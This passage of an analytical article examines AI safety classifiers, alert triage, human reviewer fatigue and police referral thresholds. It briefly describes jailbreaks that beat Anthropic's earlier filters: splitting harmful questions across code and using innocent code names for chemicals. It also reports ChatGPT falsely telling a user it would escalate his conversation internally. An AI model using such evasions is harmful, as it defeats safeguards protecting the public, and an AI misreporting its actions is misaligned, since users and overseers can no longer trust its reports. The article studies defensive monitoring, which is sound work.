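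The operator can do slightly better by ranking the alerts by the second classifier's scores instead of discarding everything below a cutoff. Reviewers can then use the 320 spare reviews to check the most suspicious alerts that the cutoff would have discarded. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the top 1,000 alerts contain about 84 real ones.

| Method | Alerts read per day | Real cases found per day | Age of alerts when read |
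|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 1,000 | 15 | 25 days after a month, and rising |
| Random sample of new alerts | 1,000 | 15 | Under a day |
| Highest first-classifier scores | 1,000 | 50 or more | Under a day |
| Everything the second classifier keeps | 680 | 81 | Under a day |
| Highest second-classifier scores | 1,000 | 84 | Under a day |

These figures assume that reviewers judge every case correctly.

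The 320 spare reviews a day also serve as a reserve. If a news event doubles the number of look-alikes, the first classifier raises about 11,070 alerts a day, and the second passes 1,179 of them to reviewers. The backlog then grows by 179 a day. After ten days it reaches 1,790, which the team can clear in about six days once traffic returns to normal. A team with only 680 reviews a day would fall behind by 499 a day and couldn't clear its backlog even after traffic returned to normal.

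### How Constitutional Classifiers++ works

Cunningham and colleagues describe a system in which Anthropic uses two stages for automatic blocking. The result doesn't go to a reviewer, so the second stage is meant to prevent wrong refusals and save computing power. It also has to work while the model is still writing its answer.

Anthropic's previous filter had one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer. Attackers got past the request classifier by scattering pieces of a harmful question through computer code. They got past the answer classifier by telling the model to use innocent names for dangerous chemicals, such as "food flavorings". Anthropic replaced both with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. Hired attackers then found fewer than half as many serious jailbreaks per attempt, but the amount of computation rose by 50%.

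To cut computing costs, Anthropic put the probe from the first section in front of the exchange classifier, which now reads only what the probe escalates. The exchange classifier is built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The probe scores the monitored model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. The system averages the recent scores so one odd word can't trigger the exchange classifier.

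The probe needs special training because each training exchange has only one label, harmful or harmless, although a harmful exchange often begins innocently. Cunningham and colleagues weight the training penalty at each position in the text by

w_t = exp(z_t) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + …)

where z_t is the probe's averaged score at position t. Suppose the scores at three positions in a benign chemistry answer are −3, 0 and 3. The weights are then 0.2%, 4.7% and 95%, so nearly all of the penalty falls on the position where the probe was most confidently wrong. This suits a filter that watches an answer as the model writes it, because one high score is enough to interrupt a harmless answer.

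The probe adds very little computation because it uses activations the model has to compute anyway. For one of Google's open models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate small model would take about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The average cost of checking an exchange is

cost = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and e is the share of traffic that the first stage escalates. Anthropic first tried a small classifier in front of a larger one. The small one cost about a third as much and escalated about 10% of traffic, which gives 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the cost of running the larger classifier on everything. More than three quarters of that went on the first stage. With a probe, c₁ is close to zero and e is 5.5%, so the cost falls to about 0.055. That is about an eighth of 0.43, the same saving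 that the paper reports. Anthropic puts the extra computing cost of the whole system at about 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first version of its classifiers.

Fewer than one in 100 escalated exchanges ends in a refusal. At 10 million exchanges a day, the probe would escalate 550,000 and the system would refuse about 5,000.

The final refusal rate is 87% below the first published version's 0.38%, but the paper's comparison of four systems suggests that much of this drop came before the probe:

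| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, as rebuilt for the paper | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the final system refused about a third less than that. But the final system refused more than the two systems before it, about 39% more than the pair of classifiers. Anthropic accepted some extra refusals to cut computation by seven eighths.

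The evidence that the final system is also harder to beat is weak. Attackers found one serious jailbreak against it in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 against the pair of classifiers. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, attackers would still find one jailbreak or none in 198,000 attempts about half the time. The improvement over the previous generation, against which attackers found 13 jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts, is more convincing, though the test conditions were not identical.

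A threshold set on one sample of traffic can also produce a different refusal rate on another. Anthropic set the thresholds of the first two systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%.

### When both stages make the same mistake

A second classifier is useful only if it correctly classifies some of the exchanges that the first got wrong. In the 6,080-alert example, it cleared 90% of the first classifier's false alarms. An operator can't assume that a classifier that scores well on ordinary look-alikes will clear as many, because the look-alikes that reach it are the ones the first classifier misclassified.

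Let each classifier fire on 5% of look-alikes, and let ρ be the correlation between their false alarms, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The share of look-alikes that set off both is

0.05 × 0.05 + ρ × 0.05 × 0.95

For 100,000 look-alikes a day, this gives the following numbers:

| Correlation of false alarms | Look-alikes that set off both | First classifier's false alarms cleared |
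|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 1,200 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 2,625 | 48% |
| 1 | 5,000 | 0% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 produces almost five times as many false alerts as independent errors would, enough to use up the budget of 1,000 reviews. The operator should therefore test the second classifier on alerts the first one raised, because multiplying two separately measured error rates will usually underestimate how often both classifiers raise a false alert.

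Two classifiers trained on the same examples are likely to share mistakes, because those examples contain the same wrong labels and omit the same kinds of benign request. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of two ordinary classifiers agreed more closely than those of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. The probe uses the guarded model's activations, while the classifiers process the text with their own models, which may explain the difference.

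But they measured this agreement on attempted jailbreaks, so it mainly shows that the two stages miss different attacks. Both stages could still raise false alarms on the same biology homework. The probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the classifiers did. If it wrongly gives a science question a very high score, the question is escalated to the second stage, where that same score makes up 55% of the final verdict.

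However accurate the second classifier is, it can't catch the ten harmful exchanges a day that the first one misses, because it only receives what the first one flags. An operator that adds a second stage should usually lower the first stage's threshold, since an extra escalation takes only a little computing power. Anthropic did this with its pair of classifiers, setting the first stage to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

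A larger or slower classifier isn't automatically a better second stage. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* covers two models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, that reason from a written policy about whether a text breaks it. On one moderation test both scored 82.9% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, and on another the smaller model scored slightly higher. OpenAI also found that ordinary classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can do better than these reasoning models, which need a lot of time and computing power. Using a reasoning model is easier to justify on 6,080 alerts than on 10 million exchanges, and it can take a minute on each alert if a reviewer is going to see it anyway.

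When the text of a request doesn't show who gave permission, as with penetration testing, the second stage needs other information, such as the account's history or proof of the user's profession.

### Fewer images for reviewers

OpenAI's new classifier for child sexual abuse images reduces reviewers' work by replacing an earlier classifier instead of adding a second one. Newsroom America reported that it raises 48% fewer flags and finds roughly as many real cases. In the 6,080-alert example, the same improvement would leave about 3,160 alerts a day, 90 of them real. Reviewers who read 1,000 of these at random each day would find 28 real cases instead of 15, but the backlog would still grow by 2,160 alerts a day. A better classifier could be enough for an operator with slightly more alerts than it can review, but an operator with six times as many alerts as it can review would also need ranking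 or a second stage.

Classifiers like this one work alongside hash matching, which compares each upload with digital fingerprints of abuse images that people have already identified. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes an earlier arrangement that used hash matching to detect known images and a classifier from the nonprofit Thorn to detect new ones. A fingerprint match needs little further judgement, so reviewers can spend most of their time on new images.

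Testing such a classifier requires a collection of confirmed abuse images to measure recall and a sample of live uploads to measure precision. The live sample contains too few abusive images to serve both purposes. OpenAI's model card for the classifier (2026) therefore separates an offline evaluation from an online one. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for reports of such material, gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases for training and testing.

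Past cases are realistic, but they contain only images that somebody found, so they probably underrepresent abuse that existing methods tend to overlook. The online comparison has a related gap, because two tools that find equally many abusive images may both miss the same others, and comparing what they flag can't reveal those.

OpenAI's estimate that flagged images are about twice as likely to show abuse is also hard to interpret without the starting rate. If the rate rose from 1% to 2%, reviewers would still see almost entirely innocent images, while if it rose from 40% to 77%, most of the images they reviewed would show abuse. The 72% at fal covers only high-confidence flags, so it doesn't settle which example is closer.

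OpenAI offers the classifier free to organisations that apply. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that an approved organisation must have a way for human reviewers to check flagged images and report them to the National Center. ROOST makes a free tool that does both. The review requirement makes sense because a mistake by the classifier could lead to a criminal report about a parent's holiday photograph, but a small company still has to find reviewers.

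Some consequences come sooner in ChatGPT. OpenAI shows a new warning to users who try to find abusive material, removes the flagged conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. Waiting for a second violation protects someone who sets off the filter once by accident. It does much less for a social worker who writes about abuse cases every day, because her job will keep causing false alarms. Before treating repeated flags as separate evidence, a reviewer should check whether they all have the same innocent cause.

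### How OpenAI reviews conversations

For threats of violence, OpenAI relies more on human judgement. *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how automated systems flag an account or conversation and trained staff then assess it. The reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because a classifier may detect a warning sign but miss what the user meant. They can dismiss the case, give it low priority, send it for a more detailed investigation, or act against the account, and users can appeal.

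Human review can also be done in two stages, and the average time per alert is calculated in the same way as for two classifiers. Suppose a first look takes one minute, a detailed review takes 20, and a fifth of the alerts need both. The average is 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5 minutes, so 680 alerts take about 57 hours, compared with about 227 if every alert got the detailed review. The saving depends on the first reviewer not dismissing real cases, which are also the hardest to recognise in a one-minute look.

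Context can take far longer than 20 minutes to read. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed the ChatGPT conversations of Allan Brooks, who spent nearly a month under the delusion that the fate of the world depended on him. The transcripts run to more than a million words, which would take a reviewer about 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute. OpenAI says that some risks only become clear over a long conversation or several conversations, so reviewers of such cases need software to find the relevant passages. They then rely on a second automated system for the context they need to correct the first.

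OpenAI's description of the process doesn't say how many alerts arrive, how many people review them or how long a case waits. In an earlier post, OpenAI said a "small team" reviewed conversations in which users planned to harm others. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to deal with. The article draws on the experience of a woman it calls Sarah, who felt as if she read people's diaries for a living.

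Her account and OpenAI's can both be accurate, because a company may have a sensible procedure for every flagged conversation but too few people to carry it out in time. This happens easily. In the first-come queue, a team that can read a sixth of its alerts is almost a month behind after a month. To judge how serious the problem is at OpenAI, outsiders would need to know what share of alerts reviewers read within a day, and how many of those read later were real.

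More reviewers would not help with harms that nobody is looking for, because reviewers can clear their whole queue without seeing any of these cases. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material while some users were becoming delusional in long conversations. The company wasn't yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

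A user's own report can also fail to reach anyone. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it, the chatbot told him that it would "escalate this conversation internally" for review by OpenAI. Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, found that this was false and that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Classifiers can thus recognise at least part of such a case, but a flag helps only if it reaches someone who can intervene.

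### When to tell the police

Harm can follow even when reviewers read a case promptly and recognise it as dangerous. OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT account, staff reviewed it, and the company banned it in June 2025. But OpenAI did not report the user to the police before the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026.

The classifier worked in this case, and the alert was not lost in a backlog. The case fell below OpenAI's strict threshold for contacting the police, and neither a more sensitive classifier nor a larger review team would have changed that. The ban stopped the user from getting further help through that account, but it also meant the company could no longer see what the user wrote there.

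The threshold for referring an account to the police involves the same trade-off as the classifier's threshold. Suppose a hypothetical company bans 5,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five of them belong to people who will attack someone. With a strict threshold, the company might refer 50 accounts, including two of the five. With a looser one, it might refer 500, including four. The police would receive 450 more reports, two of them about future attackers. Any company that lowers its threshold will also report more people who were writing fiction, venting anger or joking.

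A false referral can also do much more damage than a blocked answer. An innocent user may face a police search or an arrest because of something she typed in private. The harm from a missed attacker is greater still, which justifies accepting many false referrals. But police can also review only so many reports, and if too many are false, they may start to disregard the company's reports.

OpenAI later changed its criteria. Under the version described in April 2026, it notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user hasn't named a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The new criteria make it easier to refer someone whose intentions are clear but whose plans are vague. They also leave more to each reviewer's judgement, so two reviewers may well decide the same case differently.

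OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. We therefore can't tell how much the new criteria increased referrals or what share of them involved a real danger.

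One of the two cases OpenAI cited in support shows why the answer may stay uncertain even after an arrest. OpenAI passed information about a Brazilian farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The police accused the man of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

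If that is correct, investigators had less context than Anthropic's exchange classifier gets before it blocks an answer about chemistry. The chatbot's replies could show whether the man was developing a plan, playing out a story or responding to its suggestions. A company that asks its reviewers to judge a message in context should give the police the same context.

OpenAI has promised to publish a report on community safety every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. Rijo notes that the company hasn't committed to including referral counts by country or the number of banned accounts. The most useful additions would be the number of alerts, how long reviewers took to read them, and the share of referrals that the police considered credible.

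## What false alarms do to the people who review them

The comparison of ways to sort alerts assumed that reviewers judge every case correctly. Real reviewers don't, so the full calculation needs a third factor:

end-to-end recall = share flagged × share read in time × share judged correctly

In the example with a second classifier, 81 of the day's 100 harmful exchanges reach a reviewer. Radiologists in a study described below missed 30% of cancers. If reviewers wrongly dismiss the same share of these 81 exchanges, the operator acts on about 57.

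False alarms can reduce the last two factors in three ways. Reviewers may have too little time to read every alert. They may stop trusting the classifier and check its alerts carelessly. And people who rarely see a real case get worse at noticing one, even when they have time and are trying. All three problems are often called alert fatigue, but their remedies differ. Hiring more reviewers shortens the queue, but real cases will still make up just as small a share of the alerts each reviewer sees.

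Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue by the false positive rate, the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, and how much an analyst's accuracy has fallen since the start of a shift. As evidence for this fall in accuracy, they cite interviews with analysts and other practitioners' reports, not measured error rates.

### A security centre with 25,000 alerts a day

The 0.01% figure for real attacks in the first section comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a study of the security operations centre at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The researchers analysed 115.6 million alerts that the centre's network monitoring tool raised between 2018 and 2022. The centre has a security team of nine and averaged about 135,000 alerts a day until August 2020 and 25,000 a day from December 2020. The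 researchers compared the alerts with the centre's own investigations of successful attacks, and sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the later period by cause.

| Type of alert | What happened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True attack | The attacker got in or did damage | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt | Somebody attacked and failed | 27% |
| Benign trigger | The rule matched correctly, but the activity had a legitimate business reason | 49% |
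| Unknown | The researchers couldn't determine the cause | 24% |

An automatic system handled 45% of these alerts, which left about 13,800 a day for people. Nine analysts working every day would each have had to handle about 1,500, or one every 19 seconds of an eight-hour shift, so they can't have investigated each alert individually.

This system's precision is 0.01% if only successful attacks count as real, but at least 27% if failed ones count too. AI companies face the same choice when a user asks for help with a weapon and is refused. If the company records that alert as false because no harm followed, it will underrate its classifier and may pay too little attention to the user's next attempt. At the supercomputing centre, one intruder had scanned the network on five days about a month before breaking in. Each scan raised an alert, but the five alerts didn't stand out among hundreds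 of thousands.

The 0.01% is also a share of alerts, and a single attack can set off many. That same intruder got into a server in November 2021 through a database account with no password, and set off 1,101 alerts in about three and a half hours. The true-attack category contains 1,114 alerts, so this break-in probably accounts for nearly all of them. If so, the share without it would be about one in a million. An AI operator that counts flagged messages instead of flagged users could be misled in the same way by one persistent person.

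The first alert about the break-in came at 3:44 a.m., and an analyst recognised the attack at 7:11. This fits a pattern in the centre's records. More attacks began outside working hours than during them, while discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning. The centre runs around the clock, but with fewer people at night.

Yang and colleagues warn that one research centre with an unusually open network can't represent all security teams. They also measured the alert queue rather than the analysts' judgement, so their figures show how little time analysts had per alert but not how many alerts about real attacks they read and dismissed.

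### What "99% false positives" meant

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and then interviewed 21 from seven centres. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's impression. One survey respondent similarly said that one in 100 of the alerts they investigated was a real threat, but another said 50 in 200.

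The interviewers found that analysts used "false positive" for two different things. In a false alarm, the tool reports an event that never took place. In a benign trigger, the tool correctly detects what it is looking for, but there is an innocent explanation. For example, a tool may correctly report an outdated version of Java that the company knows about and has decided to keep. Most of the "99%" were benign triggers.

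One analyst had a customer that seemed to sell fold-down tables. Each sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The analyst couldn't switch the alarm off, since it also detected real attacks.

This distinction applies to AI filters too. A blocked cake recipe is a false alarm in the analysts' sense, while a blocked request from an authorised penetration tester is a benign trigger. Analysts often need to know what is happening in an organisation to recognise a benign trigger. One team investigated a flood of strange traffic until it learned that the network engineers at the next desks had installed a new tool without telling anyone. A person who reviews AI conversations usually can't ask the user's colleagues.

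The distinction may also explain a contradiction in earlier research. Another interview study had found that security staff didn't regard false positives as a major problem, although academics assumed they did. Analysts who think the tool is working correctly when it raises a benign trigger may not count that alert as an error, even while they complain about the number of alerts.

Analysts said in the interviews that they looked first at the tools they trusted, and that nobody has time to review a rule that fires constantly. But analysts at firms that monitor other companies' networks tended to pass on too many alarms, because they were afraid of looking incompetent or incurring fines. Reviewers at an AI company could do the same if the company blamed them for every attacker they missed but never for a needless report to the police.

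Alahmadi and colleagues recruited participants through senior managers, not at random, and didn't test how well anyone detected attacks. So their interviews are better evidence of how analysts think about alarms than of how often distrust makes them miss an attack.

### Crying wolf

The cry-wolf effect is psychologists' term for responding less, or more slowly, to true alarms because of many earlier false ones. A well-known possible example is the 2013 theft of credit card data from the American retailer Target. A new detection tool flagged the malware, and the company's security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where staff took no action. They may have distrusted the tool, but they may equally have been busy or misjudged the evidence.

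False alarms do change how people respond to alarms in controlled experiments. In 1995, James Bliss and colleagues had students work on one task while responding to alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded to alarms at about the rate the alarms were true, so those whose alarms were mostly false ignored most of them. A reviewer who did the same with a queue in which 1.5% of alerts are real would miss nearly every real case. But the students had other work to do, and a reviewer whose whole job is to read alerts has less reason to ignore them.

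Air traffic controllers are probably a better comparison. Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts warning American controllers that aircraft were too close together, and 45% of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true ones or reacted more slowly. Often the controllers had already seen the problem on their screens and redirected an aircraft before the alert came. Reviewers of AI conversations can also check the evidence, which should make them somewhat less likely to dismiss true alerts after seeing many false ones. Still, people trust alerts much more when over half are right than when only 1.5% are.

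In a 2006 review of 17 papers, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reported that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of computerized drug-safety alerts. Many overrides are correct. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied about 157,000 alerts on outpatient prescriptions, of which clinicians overrode 53%. The researchers reviewed a sample of these overrides and judged 53% of them appropriate.

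The average hides a large difference between two types of alert. Clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients' kidney function, but Nanji and colleagues judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides. The override rates alone would not have revealed this difference.

An AI operator should not use the dismissal rate as a measure of reviewer fatigue. If 1.5% of alerts are real, a perfect reviewer dismisses 98.5% of them, and a reviewer who dismisses everything unread dismisses 100%. To tell the two reviewers apart, the operator needs a second person to judge a sample of the dismissed alerts, separately for each kind of harm.

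### Why people miss rare targets

Reviewers can also miss real cases when they have plenty of time and don't resent the classifier. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes a 2005 experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search images in a simulated baggage check. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one in 100 did. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that older experiments on vigilance had found something similar, but with signals that soon vanished. Screeners, like people who review conversations, can keep looking until they are satisfied.

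In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 without into the daily work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital over nine months. This raised the share of patients with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, a change too small for the radiologists to notice. Nine months after the last of these readings, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one session of about three hours, so half the cases they saw had cancer.

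The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. In the session, all six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one found each of the other eight. The comparison is imperfect because people may behave differently when they know they are in a study. But radiologists would presumably try at least as hard when they believe a patient's life depends on it.

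A reviewer may miss more real cases because she demands more evidence before calling a case real, much like raising a filter's threshold, or because she has become worse at telling real cases from innocent ones. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to test these two explanations. People demanded much more evidence when targets were rare, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't reliably change. Professionals and novices didn't reliably differ. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

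In the mammogram study, stricter standards seem to explain only part of the rise in missed cancers. False positives fell from 27% in the session to 20% in the clinic. If the radiologists had only become stricter, and the evidence follows bell curves of equal width, they should have missed about 17% of the cancers in the clinic, but they missed 30%. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, also read these data as a sign that radiologists had become less able to distinguish cancers from healthy tissue. The study had only 50 cancers, so chance may account for some of the difference between 17% and 30%.

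A threshold that weighs the harm of misses against the harm of false alarms should require more evidence for rare events, but much less if a miss is thousands of times as bad as a false alarm. A reviewer who has dismissed the last 60 alerts will be inclined to dismiss the next one however bad a miss would be.

The effect may be much stronger for the rarest targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may simply have been harder to see.

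Not every experiment finds the effect. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013), even novices missed rare lesions in medical images no more often than common ones. The researchers suggest that the task may have been too easy, since people made few errors of any kind.

### From images to conversations

How often a reviewer sees real harm depends on the precision of her queue, not on the base rate in all traffic. In the earlier example, 1.5% of the first classifier's alerts are real, which is close to the rates in these experiments, most of which used between 2% and 5% among those that Caruso and colleagues analysed. Adding the second classifier raises the share to 12%, so reviewers should be more accurate and have less to read. It will help less with each separate kind of harm. A reviewer may see real fraud every hour but a real weapons request only once a year, and the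 game's results suggest that she would adjust to the yearly rate when she reviews alerts about weapons.

These experiments tested students, radiologists and other people who search images, so applying the results to people who read AI conversations is an inference. The inference seems safest when the reviewer is looking for something definite, such as one dangerous passage in a very long transcript. People may stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, and a reviewer who skims the last 50 pages makes the same mistake.

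Judging whether somebody means what he says is more like sorting a series of items into categories than searching a bag for a gun, and in sorting experiments rarity can have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe studies in which one category became rarer. When nobody told participants whether their answers were right, they began to include items in that category that they would previously have left out. When the experimenters did tell them, they became stricter instead, as in visual search.

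Feedback is therefore important for predicting what AI reviewers will do. Across the visual searches, telling people after each image whether they were right made the shift towards "nothing there" larger by about one standard deviation. A reviewer who dismisses an alert will rarely find out what the user did next, so she may slowly widen her idea of what is dangerous and start to report angry jokes, especially if her employer also punishes misses. If a supervisor confirms each correct dismissal, the reviewer may instead become too strict about what counts as dangerous.

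An AI company could test this on its own staff by giving reviewers the same set of conversations twice, once scattered through a normal queue and once in a queue where half the cases are harmful. It could then compare how often they missed harm and how often they raised false alarms. Evans and colleagues found a large difference with only 100 cases.

### Fewer alerts and better ranking

The simplest remedy is to raise fewer alerts. Security teams often do this by adding an exception to a noisy rule. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) measured the long-term effects of this habit in *The Exclusion Ratchet*. At the supercomputing centre, daily alerts fell by more than 80% between the two periods, partly because the rules improved and partly because a botnet's heavy scanning of the network in 2018 had inflated the earlier figure. Yang and colleagues didn't measure whether analysts caught a larger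 share of attacks afterwards.

Operators can also group alerts and rank them by risk. Risk-based alerting, a method from computer security, scores an alert partly by what else has happened on the same machine or account. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic are each unremarkable, but all three on one computer in a day suggest an infection. Companies that adopted the method have reported large gains, and one reported that the share of alerts that were real rose from 7% to 33%.

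Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) ran the first systematic test of risk-based alerting in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*. They turned the method into five signals and tried them on eight collections of alerts from one company's network and four test networks. The table gives the reasoning behind each signal and, because they did not study AI services, only a guess at how it would work on one.

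| Signal | Why it suggests an attack on a network | On an AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Many alerts close together | Attacks cause bursts of activity on one machine | Misleading for security researchers, who set off the filter every day |
| Several different kinds of alert | An attack in several steps breaks several rules | Promising, since a novelist or nurse mostly sets off one kind |
| A kind of alert that seldom occurs | Attacks depart from routine | Useful for long-standing accounts, but new users have no routine |
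| High severity rating | The rule's author considered the threat serious | Useful if weapons alerts rank above spam |
| No regular schedule | Harmless automated tasks repeat at fixed times | Useful for recognising a company's automated tests |

The researchers measured each ranking by the chance that a randomly chosen real alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A random order scores 0.5. Ranking by severity alone scored 0.72 on average, the best single signal 0.87, and a weighted combination of all five signals 0.92.

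In the example of 6,080 alerts, 90 of them real, a team that reviews 1,000 a day would see about 15 real cases if it picked alerts at random. If the scores of real and false alerts follow bell curves of equal width, the team would see about 39 with a ranking that scores 0.72 and about 75 with one that scores 0.92, for very little computing power. The improvement would probably be smaller on an AI service, because the first signal in the table would put the most active look-alike users at the top of the list. Uetz and colleagues note that harmless causes often produce many alerts of a single kind, so an AI operator should probably give more weight to the variety of alerts than to their number.

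The 0.92 measures how well the list is ordered, not how well analysts review it. Better ranking should also make real cases more common among the alerts people read first, which should reduce the rare-target effect, but the study didn't test this. Reviewers who know the list runs from most to least suspicious may pay less attention near the bottom.

Grouping alerts can remove information that a reviewer needs. The supercomputing centre's software combined one attacker's repeated scans into a single alert that didn't list the machines scanned. Yang and colleagues could identify the target in only 52% of alerts, and had to search much larger connection logs for the rest. An AI operator that shows reviewers one summary per account should let them open every flagged conversation behind it.

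### Test cases, second readers and rotation

If people miss targets because targets are rare, an operator can make them less rare by adding known cases to the queue. Many countries already do this in airports, where software projects pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and tells the screener when she has found one. Airports mainly use these images for training and to monitor staff. (An operator can also use test cases to estimate how many real ones its reviewers miss.)

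Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether such images help people find real targets. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In some rounds, the researchers added 50 displays with a T and pointed it out afterwards, which raised the share of displays with a target to 25%. In those rounds, students found more of the original targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. They took about 8% longer to decide that a display contained no T.

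But the benefit was narrow. In a second experiment, students looked for both T and O, and improved mostly on whichever letter appeared more often in the extra displays. Further experiments suggested that the extra displays work by making people expect a particular target and look for its features. An AI operator that tests its reviewers only with plainly worded bomb questions shouldn't expect them to get better at noticing a disguised request about a virus.

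Chen and Howe got a more disappointing result when they compared two ways to spend the same amount of work on imitation breast scans. In one, two people read each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person read each image, and the time saved went on extra images with known targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The extra images didn't convincingly improve people's ability to tell targets from other shapes. In the experiment with the more realistic tumours, people found more tumours but also raised more false alarms. Only 14 people did the first readings in each experiment, so the experiments could have missed a modest benefit.

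Other trials also had mixed results on false alarms. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they increased false alarms. Chen and Howe cite later experiments in which such bursts made airport screeners and specialists in cervical cancer screening better at telling targets from non-targets. Becker's students may have raised so few false alarms because a letter T is either there or not. Conversations are much more ambiguous, so test cases would probably produce some extra false referrals along with the extra catches.

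Test cases also take time to review. To raise the share of real-looking cases from 1.5% to 10% in a queue of 1,000 alerts, an operator would have to add about 95 test cases, or eight hours of reading at five minutes each. A second classifier that raises precision to 12% increases the share more and also shortens the queue. An operator that does add test cases has to make sure they can't lead to a real ban or police report. Evans and colleagues kept their planted mammograms out of official records, and told a radiologist about a planted case only if she tried to file an abnormal finding.

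Assigning two reviewers to every alert doubles the work and may help less than expected. Chen and Howe cite evidence that when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too. Two classifiers with correlated errors have the same problem, and two people who have both spent the week dismissing false alarms have had much the same training. Letting reviewers take back a decision takes less work. Although this doesn't eliminate the extra misses in difficult searches, it can in simple ones, because people sometimes press "no" out of habit and notice at once.

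Neither Becker and colleagues nor Chen and Howe tested rotation. A break may well help a tired reviewer, but the share of real alerts will be just as low when she comes back. Operators might do better to move reviewers between queues, so that those who mostly see false alarms spend part of each day on a queue where many alerts are real. That would resemble the bursts of frequent targets, whose effect wears off within a few dozen images. A few dozen alerts at five minutes each would take about three hours, so reviewers might have to switch queues more than once a day. They would probably benefit only if the real cases in both queues look alike.

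## Letting verified professionals past the filter

Even better classifiers and reviewers can judge only from the exchange, and a penetration tester's request for an exploit can read exactly like a criminal's. The tester's claim that the work is authorised doesn't distinguish them, because a criminal can make the same claim.

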